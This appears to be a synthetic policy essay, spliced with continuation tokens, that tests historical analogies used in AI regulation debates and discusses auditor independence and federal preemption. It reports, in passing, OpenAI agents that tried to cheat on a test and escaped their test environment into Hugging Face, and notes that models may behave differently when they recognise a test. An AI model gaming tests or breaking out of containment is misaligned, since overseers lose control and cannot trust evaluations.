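Governments can mostly avoid choosing between acting too early and acting too late. Sunstein himself, in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), accepts that when nobody can put a probability on a catastrophe, it can be reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case, as long as that doesn't sacrifice too much. A requirement to report serious incidents passes that test. An indefinite worldwide ban is much harder to defend on those grounds alone, because if Bostrom is right about the medicine AI could bring, the ban's worst case is that billions of people die who might have lived.

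## Testing the historical comparisons used in AI policy debates

People who argue in public about a reporting rule or a worldwide ban usually cite a precedent and rarely estimate *p* or *r*. A senator brings up social media, or an investor brings up nuclear power, and the audience has to work out what follows for AI.

### Three questions to ask

The first thing to check in a historical comparison is whether the history is accurate. Speakers usually get the events right but the cause wrong. The cause matters more, because the comparison normally depends on why something happened.

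The next test is whether the shared feature bears on the conclusion. AI developers and cigarette companies both hold most of the evidence about their own products. That is a good reason to let outsiders see the evidence but a poor reason to ban AI, since companies also hold most of the evidence about products that turn out to be harmless.

The next step is to look for an equally good case that shares the feature but ended differently. If there is one, the speaker still has to explain why AI is closer to the first case than to the second.

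### Social media, in the Senate and in Lina Khan's essay

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to act on AI before the threats became real. His history is broadly accurate, since Congress passed a children's privacy law in 1998 and did little afterwards about how platforms treat young users.

But Congress did once act early on the internet. In 1996, during a panic about online pornography, it made it a crime to send minors indecent material online. A year later, the Supreme Court struck down that part of the law because it restricted too much lawful speech between adults. Section 230, part of the same law, survived. Blumenthal has a good argument for a law on chatbots and children, where the resemblance to social media is close, but for AI in general he has shown only that Congress is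 slow.

An opinion article in the Washington Examiner calls it an "erroneous notion" that America made mistakes with the internet that it must not repeat. The article's claim is hard to believe in the case of a company that told senators less than its own researchers knew.

Khan uses Meta to argue against letting AI companies police themselves. She writes that Meta set up its own oversight measures from about 2018, that these "seemed more intended to forestall government scrutiny", and that jury trials later exposed concealed evidence of serious harm to children. The concealment is well documented, though the size of the harm is still in dispute. The comparison is directly relevant to her conclusion because AI companies that police themselves would, like Meta, be judging themselves with evidence that nobody else can see.

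Nuclear power offers the best case against Khan, but it shows self-regulation working under a government regulator, which is close to what she wants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. It graded each plant and shared the grades with the other operators' chief executives, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the following years. However, a federal regulator could close any plant that fell short.

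She is less convincing when she says that America has successfully built and regulated new technologies "from railroads to nuclear energy". Federal price controls helped push several railways into bankruptcy by the 1970s, and freight rates fell after Congress relaxed the controls in 1980. American nuclear plants have been safe, but utilities have built very few since the 1980s.

### Tobacco and oil in the California report

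After Governor Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill on large AI models, he convened a group of academic experts, whose California Report on Frontier AI Policy came out in June 2025. Rishi Bommasani, the advocate of evidence-based policy, was one of its lead writers. According to Industry Insider's *State Releases Frontier AI Policy Study Amid Looming Threat of Federal Limits*, the experts urged governments to step in early to limit harm that might be irreversible. They called their approach "trust but verify" and used the examples of tobacco and energy companies to explain why trust isn't enough.

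The tobacco comparison is sound. Cigarette companies hid what they knew, and the experts mostly asked for transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection, all of which would have made hiding it harder.

The energy comparison is weaker. Exxon's scientists predicted global warming from the late 1970s about as accurately as academics did, and the company later paid for advertisements that stressed doubt. But those scientists published much of their work in journals, and by 1990 a United Nations panel had told governments much the same thing. Governments still moved slowly because burning less fuel was expensive. If acting on a warning about AI were also expensive, transparency alone might achieve as little.

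California also has a disclosure law that works poorly. Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about chemicals that cause cancer. An unnecessary sign costs almost nothing, while a missing one can bring a lawsuit, so businesses put up signs everywhere and customers ignore them. That is a reason to send AI test results to people who can interpret them. It doesn't invalidate the tobacco comparison, which is probably the soundest that either side uses, partly because the experts used it to ask for so little.

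### Andrea Miotti and the next warning shot

Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". His companion piece, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, cites the OpenAI agents that got out of their test environment and into another company. He adds that merely slowing down would do nothing about the risk of extinction.

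The agents did break out, though Miotti's word "rogue" leaves out that they were trying to cheat on a test. The larger problem is that none of them was superintelligent, so the ban he wants would not have stopped them, but better monitoring might have. The incident supports a ban much less directly than it supports rules on how companies contain and test their models.

There are good precedents both for acting on early warnings and for holding back. Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals on earlier shuttle flights, and managers took each safe landing as a sign that the damage was acceptable. The swine flu outbreak at Fort Dix was also an early warning, but the epidemic never came. NASA could have inspected the seals more closely and delayed a launch at modest cost. Vaccinating the whole country against swine flu was a much bigger commitment, and a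 permanent worldwide ban on AI would be bigger still.

In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti explains one limit of the comparison with nuclear weapons. He writes that people control even those weapons, whereas superintelligent systems would pursue their own objectives. If he is right, this difference makes the danger worse, but it doesn't make a treaty easier to enforce.

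In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Hunt argues that a treaty is possible. Hunt admits that these are hard times for global agreements but notes that countries have settled contentious issues before. The best example is the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs, chemicals with few makers and cheap substitutes. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Anyone proposing an AI treaty has to say which of these two treaties it would resemble. Data centres are at least easier to find than hidden germ laboratories.

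### The argument from international law

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that the law already creates "an international legal obligation on states" to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They say experts broadly accept that some risk exists but can't agree on its size. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that it has grown beyond the environment to cover threats to humanity's existence. Human rights law adds the right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. If they are right that the principle and this right together establish the duty, no new treaty is needed to create it.

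This is an argument from precedent, so the same questions apply. Druzin and colleagues concede that lawyers still debate exactly what the precautionary principle entails. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that no definition is universally accepted and that scholars have identified at least 19.

The courts have also been cautious about the precautionary principle. SourceWatch's *Precautionary principle* quotes a judge in a 1995 case about French nuclear tests, who wrote that the principle was "gaining increasing support as part of the international law of the environment". The judge was dissenting at the International Court of Justice, and the majority dismissed the case. In 2010 the court refused to let precaution reverse the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills. It was more receptive in a 2025 opinion on climate change, where it used precaution as a guide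 to how much care states must take. So Druzin and colleagues describe a direction in which the law may be moving.

The right to life covers threats that a government can reasonably foresee, and the dispute about loss of control is largely over whether it is foreseeable. Ethics Unwrapped, a programme at the University of Texas, makes the related objection that most versions of the precautionary principle require some threshold of scientific knowledge as well as a serious threat, and that expert disagreement leaves it unclear whether AI meets that threshold.

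The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons is an awkward precedent for Druzin and colleagues. The judges could not decide whether using the weapons would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake. It would be surprising if international law were unclear about that but clearly required governments to restrict a hazard whose existence experts dispute. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, also do not accept the court's general jurisdiction.

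Even if the professors are right, the duty would not determine which rule a government should adopt. The Rio Declaration calls only for cost-effective measures from states "according to their capabilities", and a requirement to report serious incidents might be enough. The professors' argument therefore gives respectable support for some government action, but almost none for a ban.

A legislature can avoid this dispute by writing the principle into law. A Hawaii bill would do so for AI in terms much like the Wingspread statement's, including placing the burden of proof on the innovator. *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, calls the principle "a laser-focused way to kill off any new technology". Congress put a similar burden on drug companies in 1962, and the industry survived, though it introduced far fewer new drugs.

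### Nuclear power in Marc Andreessen's manifesto

The best-known attack on precaution is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. He lists the precautionary principle among his enemies and asserts that it "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power".

That history is wrong. West German officials developed the principle in the 1970s to deal with air pollution, while their country was building reactors. In the United States, utilities cancelled the reactors they ordered in the late 1970s because electricity demand had slowed and both interest rates and construction costs had risen. Safety rules that became stricter during construction added to those costs, so Andreessen has a point if he means cautious regulation in general.

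The European Union has had the precautionary principle in its treaties since 1992, and the OECD reports that nuclear power supplies about a quarter of its electricity. The American share is under a fifth. (Most of the European reactors are older than the treaty, so this shows only that the principle didn't stop them.)

Andreessen uses nuclear power to support his claim that any slowing of AI "will cost lives". Precaution can kill, as Germany's reactor closures probably did. But he leaves out thalidomide, an equally good case for the other side, in which the regulator Frances Kelsey spared American babies by delaying approval. He also calls deaths that an unbuilt AI would have prevented "a form of murder". By that standard Kelsey, despite stopping thalidomide, would be a murderer for every useful drug she delayed.

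The economist John Quiggin (2023) offers a different counterexample, solar power, which he calls the biggest single example in favour of techno-optimism, with about 400 gigawatts added in a year, almost as much as all the nuclear capacity in the world. Its costs collapsed after generous early support from governments. *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (Axios, 2023) argues that Andreessen would have had a powerful argument if he had stopped at the lives AI could save, before adding what amounts to an enemies list. That seems right, since the case for counting forgone benefits doesn't need the origin story, which is false.

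### Cars, Walkmans and passports

*Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, makes a more careful case against precaution. Published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank in Washington, it recommends that governments wait and craft "targeted solutions for specific problems if they occur". Castro and McLaughlin support this with examples of past fears that now look foolish, though several look less foolish in light of what happened next.

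| Technology | What people feared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, around 1900 | Dust, illness and lost jobs, so some towns wanted bans | Cars have killed more than 3.5 million Americans, and safety rules from the 1960s onwards sharply cut the death rate per mile |
| Transistors, 1960s | Cheap hidden microphones, so one politician wanted to license all bugging equipment | Congress rejected broad licensing but in 1968 outlawed devices made mainly for secret eavesdropping |
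| Walkman, 1982 | Accidents, so a New Jersey town banned headphones for people crossing the street | Some pedestrians do get hurt this way, but too few to justify the ban |
| Passport chips, 2005 | Strangers reading passports from a distance | The State Department added shielding and an electronic lock before issuing the passports |
| Google Street View | Loss of privacy | Google blurred faces, and in 2010 admitted that its cars had also collected data from home Wi-Fi networks |

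Castro and McLaughlin say fears that chips would be used to track people "never materialized". For passports, one reason may be that officials listened to the critics and changed the design. Many lists of false alarms have this problem, because a warning that people heed in time leaves no victims and looks mistaken.

The cases do support two of the paper's conclusions, that bans are usually a bad response and that narrow rules work better, but they don't support waiting until the harm occurs. The passport designers fixed the problem before it caused harm, and it would have been much harder to fix once millions of people were carrying the passports.

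Unlike Andreessen, Castro and McLaughlin accept that precaution "makes sense" for nuclear power, because a mistake could be catastrophic. They would presumably accept it for AI too if AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2019 they rejected that premise by quoting experts who compared accidentally creating a murderous AI to accidentally building a space station out of Lego. The heads of leading AI companies now say that the danger is real. These leaders may be wrong, but nothing about the Walkman is evidence that they are.

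### The early internet and the drug regulator

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites the success of the early internet. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), he complains that precautionary rules treat algorithms as "guilty until proven innocent". Courts presume innocence because it is terrible to punish an innocent person. Making a company wait for approval does less harm, though the company loses money and customers sometimes lose something useful.

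Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, told a House subcommittee that America leads the world in computing because Congress let digital technology be "born free" in the 1990s. Congress did regulate online businesses lightly. But the Defense Department had funded the internet's early development, and federal rules had made telephone companies open their lines to independent data services, which is how millions of people first got online. America also led the world in chips and software before the 1990s. Light regulation probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the lead it explains.

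The third question is easy to answer here, because social media is part of the same internet and grew up under the same laws. Light rules let the American digital economy grow to about a tenth of national output by 2022, but they also let Meta keep its research private for years. The TechRadar column *Everyone is wrong about AI regulation* looks at the same history and calls for compromise rules that work across states and with other countries. Thierer has a decent argument for regulating ordinary AI products lightly, but it doesn't extend to dangers like engineered pathogens, which the early internet never posed.

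Thierer's testimony was mainly about stopping states from writing their own AI laws. He cited aviation, railways, and food and drug safety as fields in which Congress had overridden the states, but Congress also gave federal agencies real power in those fields. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new type of airliner before the manufacturer can sell it for passenger service. The precedents therefore support a strict national regulator at least as well as a light one. Thierer's position goes partway toward strict regulation, since he wants a federal body to oversee the safety of frontier models and would consider new transparency rules.

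Richards, who testified on the other side, told the House Judiciary Committee that denying states the power to regulate new technology would be "a huge mistake". The ozone case partly supports him, since Oregon's legislature voted to ban CFC spray cans in 1975, three years before the federal ban.

Bronwyn Howell of the conservative American Enterprise Institute argues against following an old model. In AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), she uses drug approval as the typical case of precaution, in which a company must test its product under supervision and carry the burden of proof. She thinks that risk rules of this kind are "not well suited" to systems like ChatGPT and prefers rules for particular applications. Her account of drug approval is accurate. (The EU liability directive that she lists among its descendants never became law, because the European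 Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.)

She is probably right that a single test before release is a poor fit for a chatbot with so many uses. But drug regulators can't foresee everything either, and as Howell notes, they keep monitoring a drug after it goes on sale. AI regulators could do the same. Rules for particular applications would have missed the model that broke into Hugging Face, and so would rules that apply only at release.

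### The Trump administration's races

The Trump administration prefers to compare AI development to a race. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it wrote that Americans had to win in AI "just like we won the space race". That November it launched a science programme called the Genesis Mission by executive order, describing it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". When asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece.

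The United States won the race to the Moon even though it paused to fix a serious problem. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft. It had some luck, because the Soviet Union lost a cosmonaut that April and flew no crews for 18 months. Each country was able to pause partly because the other had paused too.

The Manhattan Project fits the administration's purpose even less well. The United States started it for fear of a German bomb, but Germany had largely given up on building one by 1942, and the Americans didn't find out until late 1944. The government ran the project itself, in great secrecy, and in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under public control. Before the first test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and concluded that it could not. They had heeded a warning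 of human extinction that proved false, and checking it took only a few people doing calculations by hand.

So the comparisons are fair as calls for ambition and public money, but they fail the second question when used as reasons to avoid regulation, because neither programme worked by avoiding it.

Hindustan Times' *Heed Amodei and Altman, frame AI regulations now* reports that Trump also called the AI companies' safety warnings a "hoax" in September 2026. Vice President JD Vance compared the companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse. The comparison is odd because, in the legend, Cassandra warned the Trojans about the horse and they ignored her.

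The administration's actions have been less consistent than its speeches. In 2026 it set up voluntary reviews of AI models before release and used export controls to keep foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Vance has told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". The Washington Examiner article accuses the administration of "skittishly" abandoning its light touch.

### Which inconvenient cases each side mentions

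One might expect advocates of regulation to leave out heeded warnings that proved overblown, and opponents to leave out those that proved right. The first expectation holds up fairly well. Khan cites no false alarm, and neither does Kyler, an environmental campaigner in Georgia who wants governments to apply the Wingspread rule to AI. Kyler could have learned something about the rule's drawbacks from food irradiation.

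Some advocates have stopped citing history. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari instead cite warnings from scientists and engineers who work on AI. These warnings are arguably better evidence about AI than those of the asbestos inspectors, because they come from people who know the technology.

The second half needs correcting. Castro and McLaughlin accept precaution for nuclear power, and Thierer relies on the laws that regulate aircraft and medicines. Another opponent of a ban goes further. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, the writer wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful AI systems. He says that every major technology has needed something similar, and his list includes aviation, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA. (It also includes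 the printing press, for which the testing and approving mostly meant censorship.)

These opponents generally praise the regulators that came out of past warnings and say little about the warnings themselves. Andreessen and Thierer never mention CFCs, the hardest case for anyone who wants to wait for proof, because the American government banned them from most spray cans based on a theory that turned out to be right. Advocates of precaution seldom mention recombinant DNA, although it ought to help their case, because the precaution was mistaken but brief and did limited damage.

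## Choosing measures and keeping regulators independent

Most people on both sides of these debates would accept some rule for AI, but they disagree about which rule and who should enforce it. The European Environment Agency's twelve lessons from its first 14 cases offer some guidance, although its editors had physical hazards such as asbestos and infected cattle in mind.

### The twelve lessons applied to AI

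| Lesson | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Allow for effects nobody has thought of | With changes | The warning signs are different, such as the ability to act unsupervised or to make copies of itself |
| 2. Monitor for the long term and follow up early warnings | With changes | Results go out of date within months, so some monitoring has to be continuous |
| 3. Look for blind spots | Yes | Rules that start at release miss models that companies use only internally |
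| 4. Don't let one discipline shut out the others | Yes | Computer scientists can test a model, but epidemiologists know how to count harm to its users |
| 5. Judge a technology by how people really use it | With changes | A model may behave differently when it recognises a test |
| 6. Check claimed benefits as hard as risks | Yes | Anthropic cut its own estimate of productivity gains by at least a third within two months |
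| 7. Compare alternatives | No, except for single uses | A general-purpose technology has no single substitute |
| 8. Listen to workers, users and neighbours | With changes | Parents and users know about chatbots, but the people closest to loss of control are the developers' own staff |
| 9. Take account of different groups' values | Yes | How long to delay depends on whose interests count, which no test can settle |
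| 10. Keep regulators independent | Yes | Companies have the evidence, the computing power and many of the experts |
| 11. Remove institutional obstacles | With changes | The obstacles are slow legislatures and, in the US, a dispute over whether states may act |
| 12. Act on reasonable grounds for concern | With changes | It suits cheap or temporary measures better than permanent ones |

Judging a technology by its real use (lesson 5) matters even more for AI than for chemicals. In 1931, British officials wrote dust rules for asbestos factories but left out the people who installed asbestos. An AI regulator would make a similar mistake by testing a model only once, before release. OpenAI's results after the Hugging Face break-in varied enormously with the safeguards in place, so a regulator can learn little from a test result without knowing the set-up. The regulator also needs records of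 what the model does afterwards, including inside the company.

Long-term monitoring (lesson 2) still makes sense for chatbots, because nobody knows what five years of confiding in one does to a teenager. For the most capable models, an annual check would be too slow. *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, takes a sensible approach. It would make the largest developers hire government-licensed auditors, and an auditor who concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held would have to tell the government within seven days.

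The advice to act on reasonable grounds (lesson 12) needs the most care because it is based on missed warnings, which give no evidence of what is lost by acting on a false one. Reasonable grounds may be enough to demand reports or delay a risky test, but they don't justify every proposed measure.

Independence (lesson 10) matters most, because a regulator that depends on an industry will struggle to apply the other eleven lessons. American regulators have lost their independence in at least two ways that could also affect AI regulators.

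### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to keep nuclear technology under civilian control. In 1954 it told the commission to encourage private nuclear power and also to protect the public from its dangers.

In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published a study estimating that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. In 1964 and 1965 its researchers repeated the study for the larger reactors utilities were planning, and the estimate rose to about 45,000. The commission didn't release the second study until 1973, after critics threatened to sue for it. In 1972 it held hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would work in a serious accident, and several of its own researchers testified that they had doubts. The commission had meanwhile moved some of its safety research money to a new type of reactor that it was keen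 to build.

The commissioners needn't have been corrupt. They had two jobs, and every unfavourable safety finding made one of them harder.

Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, giving its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the promotion of nuclear power to a separate agency. This helped, but many of the new regulator's staff had come from the old commission, and a presidential inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the regulator.

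The FRONTIER Act would repeat the arrangement that Congress ended in 1974. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the new regulator would be an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The Commerce Department's main job is to help American business, including by promoting exports of American AI. It also decides which advanced chips companies may sell to China. By May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including some buyers now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). An AI safety regulator inside that department would answer to a secretary who also wants American AI companies to sell more.

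### Boeing's certification engineers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's engineers act on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers, and they reported to its staff. From 2009 Boeing ran its own certification unit, choosing, paying and managing the engineers who judged its planes. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

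Boeing had added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's command, based on a reading from a single sensor. During development the company made the software much more powerful, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the plane didn't fully understand the change. The FAA also agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died.

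The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed 157 more people. The FAA itself decided to keep the planes flying, so delegation can't explain the whole disaster. In 2020 Congress kept the delegation system but required the FAA to approve the engineers Boeing chose and barred managers from interfering with them.

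AI companies now propose something similar. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. The Boeing case is a warning that access isn't enough, because Boeing's engineers could see nearly everything but worked for the company they were judging.

### The cigarette label of 1965

A weak rule can be worse than no rule if it prevents a stronger one. In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. That June the Federal Trade Commission announced that cigarette packs and advertisements would have to warn that smoking was dangerous and could cause death.

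Congress overrode the FTC in 1965 with a law that required a much milder warning on cigarette packs, "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", and none in advertisements. The law barred the FTC, states and cities from requiring anything more until July 1969. The label also helped the companies in court, where they could argue that sick smokers had been warned.

The expiry date proved valuable. As it approached, the federal broadcasting regulator proposed banning cigarette advertisements from radio and television, and Congress enacted a ban that began in 1971. But the same law permanently barred states from restricting cigarette advertising for health reasons. In 2001 the Supreme Court relied on that provision to strike down Massachusetts' limits on outdoor cigarette advertisements near schools. Congress gave states back part of this power in 2009, 44 years after the first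 label law.

### Federal proposals to override state AI laws

American states have written most of the AI safety rules so far, and technology companies want a single federal law to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

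In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a compromise, the draft Great American AI Act. It combined federal safety rules with a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Bullock called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought the override would make it do more harm than good. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the override.

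In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Its Section 9 would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce general laws.

The comparison with cigarettes is only partly fair. Congress replaced a strong warning with a weak one in 1965, whereas the FRONTIER Act is in some ways tougher than the state laws it would override. For instance, it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. The two cases would become more alike if new evidence showed that the federal rules were too weak, because the override in Section 9 has no expiry date and states would have to wait for Congress to change the law. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow. If he is right, a weak federal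 law could last a long time.

Industry has a reasonable case for a single rulebook. At a December conference covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who runs a technology trade group, said some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do so. But the FRONTIER Act wouldn't solve that problem, because Section 9 leaves age checks to the states. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objected even to a temporary override of state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

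In November Trahan proposed a different kind of override, floor preemption. The federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force, much as states may set a higher minimum wage than the federal one. Under this rule Massachusetts could have kept its limits on cigarette advertisements. Courts would probably have to decide which state laws are "more protective", a question Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also raises. Obernolte has not endorsed the change, according to Politico, but Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November.

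### DuPont's promise to stop

A company can also promise to regulate itself. In 1975 DuPont ran full-page newspaper advertisements defending CFCs, according to the Multinational Monitor (1990). It also promised to stop making them if someone demonstrated that they threatened health. Over the next decade, according to Smith (1998), DuPont led the industry's opposition to further controls and publicly denied that the science supported them.

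On 22 February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to keep its pledge. By then scientists had known about the ozone hole for almost three years and had tied it to chlorine the previous autumn. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March. The Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* quotes him as repeating the pledge and adding that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

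Later that month an international scientific panel announced that the ozone layer over the Northern Hemisphere had thinned by 1.7 to 3%. Three weeks after Heckert's refusal, DuPont said it would phase out CFCs, which brought in $600 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The company gave no timetable, but NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* says production would end as substitutes became available.

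DuPont later attributed the decision to the panel's report and DuPont's "evaluation of that science". Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that commercial interest shaped DuPont's approach, because CFCs were becoming less profitable and regulation was likely to create a market for more profitable replacements. Both accounts could be true, since a company can more easily accept evidence against a product when it has a replacement to sell.

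The promise still gave the senators something to hold DuPont to, and it made the refusal embarrassing. But DuPont had never said what evidence would be enough, and it alone judged whether anyone had provided it. A panel that the company didn't control seems to have forced the decision. By then the Montreal Protocol had also committed governments to cutting CFCs, so DuPont's competitors faced limits too.

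### AI developers' promises to pause

In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models.

Anthropic revised that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's promise now depends on its own judgement of how dangerous the model is and how far ahead the company is. The argument for the revision is that a developer that pauses alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. DuPont's history gives this some support, since DuPont agreed to stop only after a treaty had bound its rivals. It is also better for a company to drop a promise openly than to break it when the time comes. But the revision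 left outsiders with much less to hold Anthropic to.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve alignment and to protect its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, from theft. It is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (Qatar Day, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop a more advanced one.

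Anthropic's six-week delay compares well with the conduct of DuPont, which kept producing CFCs for years while insisting that nobody had met its condition for stopping. Anthropic acted before anyone could show a problem. Mathur reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial when leading American developers are often only a few months apart. An outsider can't tell whether the extra safeguards will be enough. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. That means Anthropic will also decide when the delay ends.

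Amodei himself wants a law that takes some of these decisions away from companies. Under his proposal, regulators could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. If Congress passed it, the law would settle who decides whether a risk is acceptable, which DuPont's promise left open.

### Who oversees AI developers now

As of December 2026, few of the bodies that check AI developers can stop them from doing anything.

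| Arrangement | Who chooses the checkers | Who pays | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission | EU budget | Fines, and restrictions on sale in the EU |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Taxpayers | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department | Taxpayers | None |
| White House accord | The companies | The companies | None |
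| Illinois audit law | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | The auditor can only report |
| Evaluators inside companies | The company invites them | Often donors | None |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer, from licensed firms | The developer | The Commerce Secretary can suspend it |

The EU AI Office is the strongest of them. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. It shares the Atomic Energy Commission's problem to some extent, because the European Commission also expects it to encourage AI innovation in Europe.

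The British and American institutes test models but aren't regulators, and they depend on developers for access. Both are part of departments whose job includes helping the technology industry grow.

Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it.

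Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring independent audits, which IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* calls the main distinguishing feature of the Illinois bill. The FRONTIER Act would replace that requirement with a federal one. California chose a registry of AI auditors, which can show the public who does this work but doesn't change who hires them.

Evaluators inside companies depend most on goodwill. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it is better protected than Boeing's engineers were. But OpenAI chose to let METR's investigators in after the Hugging Face break-in, and a company can always refuse. The auditor in Meta's settlement with the states is in a stronger position because Meta agreed to give the auditor access in order to end a lawsuit.

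### Why it matters who pays the auditor

Good experimental evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required factories to hire auditors to check their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the regulator on an experiment with 473 plants, published in 2013. Some plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the auditors' readings.

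The auditors the plants chose kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each one mattered. Judging whether an AI model is safe is much harder than measuring smoke, which is a reason for more concern, because an auditor can bias a difficult judgement more easily than a meter reading.

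The FRONTIER Act would let very large developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, choose and pay their auditors. As partial protection, the Commerce Department would license the auditors and write rules on conflicts of interest, and Congress's spending watchdog would report every year on how independent the auditors were. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to check an auditor's findings, similar to the rechecking in Gujarat.

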